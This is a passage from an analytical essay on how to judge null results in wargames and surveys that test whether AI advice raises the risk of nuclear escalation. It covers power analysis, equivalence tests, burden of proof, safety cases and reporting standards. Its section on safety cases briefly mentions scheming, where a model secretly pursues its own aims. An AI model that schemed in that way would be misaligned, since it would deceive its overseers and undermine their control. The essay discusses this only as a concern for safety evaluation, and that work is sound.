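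This was a proposal, but some regulators had already shifted the burden of proof. In 1989 the European countries in the Oslo Commission, which regulated dumping in the north-east Atlantic, agreed to phase out the dumping of industrial waste. They allowed exceptions only if someone could show the commission that the waste did no harm at sea and that there was no practical alternative on land.

Requiring 95 percent power ensures that every null result would also pass an equivalence test with the specified effect as the margin. At that power, the specified effect is 1.96 + 1.645, or about 3.6, standard errors from zero. A null result is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and its 90 percent confidence interval extends another 1.645, so the interval must stop short of the specified effect. At 80 percent power, the effect is only 2.8 standard errors from zero, so a null result could fail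 the equivalence test.

An experiment needs about 104 independent players per arm to have 95 percent power to detect an effect of 0.5 SD, and about 650 per arm for 0.2 SD. A smaller study can still pass an equivalence test if the averages in its arms are close. Requiring 95 percent power is most useful when a paper reports only the sample size and "not significant", without a confidence interval.

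### When no study would be good enough

A demanding standard can also do harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects to rules that forbid an activity until someone proves it safe. Doing nothing also carries risks, so a regulator who applied such a rule consistently would have to forbid inaction too.

Suppose that a new early-warning system has a 10 percent chance of doubling the risk of nuclear use in a crisis, from 1 to 2 percent, and a 90 percent chance of lowering it to 0.8 percent. The expected risk with the system is

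0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.8% = 0.92%

which is lower than the 1 percent without it. A ministry that insisted on being 95 percent sure of no harm would reject the system and accept the higher risk. With these numbers, the system is worth having until the chance that it is harmful reaches about 17 percent. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for a real system, but the example shows that refusing one is not automatically the cautious choice.

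Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends putting the burden of proof on those who create a risk, partly because this requires companies to research the dangers of what they sell. The same rule seems right for military AI, because the company or ministry that wants a system is usually best placed to pay for large tests. But the rule also gives control over the evidence to a party with a stake in the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a reporting standard for AI companies, notes that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. If a sponsor has to prove safety, outsiders need to see every test it ran.

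A standard that no study could meet would also keep any evidence from counting against warnings about AI. If researchers ruled out an effect of 0.2 SD with about 430 players per arm, a critic could ask them to rule out 0.1 SD, which takes about 1,700 per arm, and then to test another scenario. People who warn that AI causes escalation should therefore say roughly how large an increase they expect, and in what kind of crisis. Suppose a scholar predicts that AI advice will raise the share of leaders who order a strike from 20 percent to at least 30 percent. If the advice had no effect, a trial with about 200 independent players per arm would have an 80 percent chance of ruling out an increase that large. If the trial did rule it out, the scholar should withdraw the prediction for that kind of crisis, though smaller increases would remain possible.

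A claim about the evidence is also separate from a decision about the system. A study that cannot show that an effect is negligible has not shown that AI is dangerous, and a ministry may reasonably adopt a system whose effect on escalation is unknown if the expected benefits are large. Hilborn and Peterman give similar advice for fisheries, where managers have to set policy whatever the state of the evidence. They want scientists to combine power analysis with decision analysis, which compares the likely consequences of each option. A ministry that adopts such a system should say that it is accepting an unknown risk, not that research has found no risk.

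### Claims of different strength

A claim of "no effect" can be about anything from one game to AI and war in general. The table lists five such claims from weakest to strongest. Each requires the evidence in its own row and in every row above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| We detected no difference in this game | Arms that differ in whatever the claim is about, and a test that counts independent units |
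| In this game, any increase was smaller than a stated amount | A published interval, and a positive control showing that the game could register a change |
| In this game, any increase was negligible | A smallest effect of interest, justified and preregistered, that lies above the whole interval |
| Any increase is negligible in crises of this kind | Similar results from many scenarios and from different groups of players or models, with an interval that treats scenarios as a sample |
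| AI has a negligible effect on escalation | Similar results for different uses of AI, kinds of crisis and kinds of leader, including the rare severe outcomes, with every game on record |

Organisers can work out which claims their game could support before they invite anyone. If they care about effects of 0.5 SD and can recruit fewer than about 23 independent players per arm, even identical average results in both arms would not let them call the effect negligible. They could then change the design so that each player sees both versions, find partners to run the same game elsewhere, or say in advance that the game will support only the weaker claims.

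The first row depends on the wording of the claim as much as on the statistics. If every arm has an AI adviser and only its accuracy differs, researchers can make a claim about the effect of accuracy but not about the effect of having an adviser.

A claim about "crises of this kind" requires many more human players than a claim about one game. Suppose the effect of AI averages zero across scenarios but varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.2 SD, and researchers want to show that the average is below 0.2 SD in either direction. With 200 independent players in each scenario, they would need about 15 scenarios, or 3,000 players, for an 80 percent chance of success. A single scenario would take 858 players, but the result would apply only to that scenario.

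Even if a study of this kind finds a negligible average effect, AI could still have a larger effect in some crises. With the variation in this example, AI would raise escalation by more than 0.2 SD in about one scenario in six. Governments cannot choose which crises they face, so researchers who make the fourth claim should report how much the effect varies as well as its average.

Results from one language model may not carry over to another. League and Dawson propose testing whether they do in the last of three planned studies. It comes last because it needs the most computing power and access to several models. The test would show whether researchers can draw lasting conclusions about language models as a class or only about particular models. Until that is known, a claim of no effect should name the model and version tested.

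Researchers are unlikely to support the last claim in the table by counting nuclear strikes in games with human players, because detecting an increase from 1 to 2 percent would take about 2,300 games per arm. They would have to rely partly on less extreme outcomes and explain why those are good substitutes.

### The requirements applied to four studies

The next table compares the CSIS wargames, the Stanford wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, the survey of British MPs by Schwartz and Horowitz, and the Livermore games by League and Dawson. The statistical entries are estimates. Those for CSIS and Stanford assume that the players or teams decided independently, and those for Livermore assume three runs of each set-up.

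| | CSIS | Stanford | British MPs | Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | Knowledge of a rival's AI | Accuracy of an AI weapon and training of its crew | Whether Putin or a computer would decide to launch | Red's weapons and whether Red had a set goal |
| Comparison without AI or automation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Independent units | At most 29 players | 48 teams | 117 MPs | A few runs per set-up |
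| Effect detectable with 80% power | 1.04 SD | About 40 points | About 6 points | None, since three runs against three cannot reach significance |
| What a null result rules out | Effects over 0.63 SD, if the arms tied | Effects over 24 points, if the groups tied | Effects outside about −3 to 4 points | Nuclear use in over 63% of runs |
| Sign that the outcome could change | Risk ratings rose after a wider attack | China's posture changed later choices | Explicit threats raised estimates by about 4 points | A set goal led to nuclear use |
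| Settings | One fictional crisis | One crisis near Taiwan | One crisis over Estonia | One border dispute, with an unnamed model |

The MPs' answers support the strongest claim, though a narrow one. In this scenario, automating an explicit threat changed their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by no more than about 4 points. If Schwartz and Horowitz had justified a 5-point margin in advance, they could have called the effect on that estimate negligible. The finding does not extend to the MPs' willingness to cross the red line, which did change.

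The CSIS evidence supports the claim that, in one fictional crisis, 29 players showed no detectable difference in the severity of their first responses, whether or not they knew how a rival's AI compared with their own. Any report of this result should also state that even an observed difference of zero would not have ruled out a shift of half a standard deviation. The evidence does not support a claim about whether AI causes escalation, because every arm of the study included AI.

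The "No Effect" entries in the Stanford results also belong in the first row of the table of claims. They would belong in the second row if there were an interval for each action and evidence that the first-move choices could change. The teams' reaction to China's posture came too late in the game to provide that evidence.

A small study is not misleading if its conclusion matches its data, as League and Dawson's does. They had the least data, and they wrote that a few runs could not distinguish between explanations. They treated the absence of nuclear strikes in their first two set-ups as a reason to design a larger experiment.

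### Safety cases

One way to make such requirements binding is to ask for a safety case, which is a written, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists recent attempts to adapt them to advanced AI by groups such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. These cover cyberattacks, model misuse and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

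One of the listed templates is for an "inability argument", which holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Null results can support this argument. If a model repeatedly fails at tasks an attacker would need done, and the tests were hard enough to be informative, it probably cannot help the attacker much. The argument works poorly for escalation, because any language model can recommend a strike. The danger depends on when it does so and how officials respond, so a safety case would need evidence about people using the system.

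For example, a ministry might want a model to summarise intelligence for officials in a crisis. The main claim of the safety case could be that the summaries will not raise the share of officials who recommend a strike by more than 5 percentage points. Four claims would support it: that officials in trials worked both with and without the summaries, that the interval for the increase stayed below 5 points, that the scenarios resembled the crises the ministry expects, and that the version in service is the one the ministry tested. A reviewer could see at once that a null result from 29 players would not support the second supporting claim. The safety case should also include an expiry condition, such as the supplier updating the model.

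It is unclear who would demand such a study. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover military decision support. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects to letting AI developers set the thresholds, and argues that the models behind defence systems should meet the same established risk thresholds as other safety-critical equipment. Engineers have such thresholds for physical failures, but there seems to be no comparable public figure for how much a decision aid may raise the chance of a strike, so a government would first have to choose one.

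Until then, officials may be tempted to borrow evidence from related tests. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) found 413 papers with evaluations, datasets and tools in and around the field, but warns against counting the whole set as direct evidence about statecraft. A model's good record in network security, for example, is weak evidence of the advice it would give in a crisis over Taiwan.

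### Reporting standards

A reporting standard requires less than a safety case, because it specifies what researchers should disclose but not what their results must be. McCaslin and colleagues wrote one such standard, STREAM, with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers tests of whether a model has knowledge that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but McCaslin and colleagues expect it would be fairly easy to extend to other dangers.

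McCaslin and colleagues ask several questions that would have been useful for the studies of escalation. They want a report to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, which is close to naming a smallest effect of interest. They also ask for the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with human performance. The report should say what evidence would show its conclusions to be wrong, whether the researchers preregistered this, and whether anyone involved disagreed with the interpretation.

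A study of escalation should also describe all rules like the menu of moves, the territorial rewards and the accident rule in Payne's study, because Payne's results may have depended on them. It should give the language of the prompt and any goal the model received. The uncertainty measure needs care, because a researcher could appear to meet a requirement to report uncertainty by giving a very narrow interval from many runs of a few scenarios.

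STREAM also has a sensible way to handle details that would be dangerous to publish. The company gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. Organisers of classified wargames could similarly ask an outside statistician with a security clearance to confirm how many games took place, how many people played, and whether the published interval is correct, without revealing the scenario.

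McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. Perfect reporting would not make up for a game having only 29 players, but readers would know what the game could not rule out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI companies' reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, with STREAM's questions, partly to learn which questions companies would find difficult to answer. A similar comparison of published AI wargames would be quick to do.

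*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin et al., 2025), a review, offers recommendations and safety considerations for using language models in open-ended wargames, where players can describe any move they like. These games are harder to score than those with a menu of moves, so researchers who report a null result from one should also publish their scoring rules.

### Games that are meant to explore

Some wargamers would object that these requirements don't suit the purpose of their games. Panda and Reddie distinguish games that educate players from games that answer a question. The second group includes both exploratory games about new problems and games designed for repeated play. When a game is played only once or twice, much of its value comes from learning how and why the players made their decisions, partly through the discussion afterwards. The organisers may learn which sources of intelligence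 players ignore, or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive.

In Cohen's experience (*Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, 2026), good designers of professional wargames treat a game as an expensive research project that happens once, and how it ends may matter less than what happens along the way. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider argue for wargames because other evidence about rare events is scarce. That scarcity is also a good reason to run a game that is too small for statistical analysis.

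All this justifies running small games, and a team that wants to find out what could go wrong should not have to recruit 400 players. But organisers who defend a game on those grounds cannot also use it to report that AI had no effect, because that is a claim about outcomes. The CSIS researchers randomly assigned players to arms, tested the differences for significance and drew a conclusion from those tests, so readers are entitled to ask how large a difference the tests could have missed.

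Exploratory games are also much better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. If one team launches an attack because it misunderstood an AI warning, the organisers learn that this can happen, at least in a game. They learn little if no team does, because even if such a misunderstanding occurred in one game in ten on average, there would be a 66 percent chance of seeing none in four games.

What players say can still make a null result more informative. If the groups being compared behave alike and nobody mentions the AI, the players may not have noticed it. If they discuss its advice at length and explain why they rejected it, the null result is more likely to reflect a deliberate choice. Their reasons also suggest when the result might not hold. For example, players who reject the AI's advice because it contradicts their intelligence reports may follow it when they have no reports.

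Players' discussions can also suggest what to test next, whatever the significance tests found. The CSIS players worried that Purple's automated warning systems would misread extra surveillance. To test this, researchers could have a second team play Purple and record how it responds to the surveillance. The team would see the surveillance through an automated warning system in one arm and through human analysts in the other.
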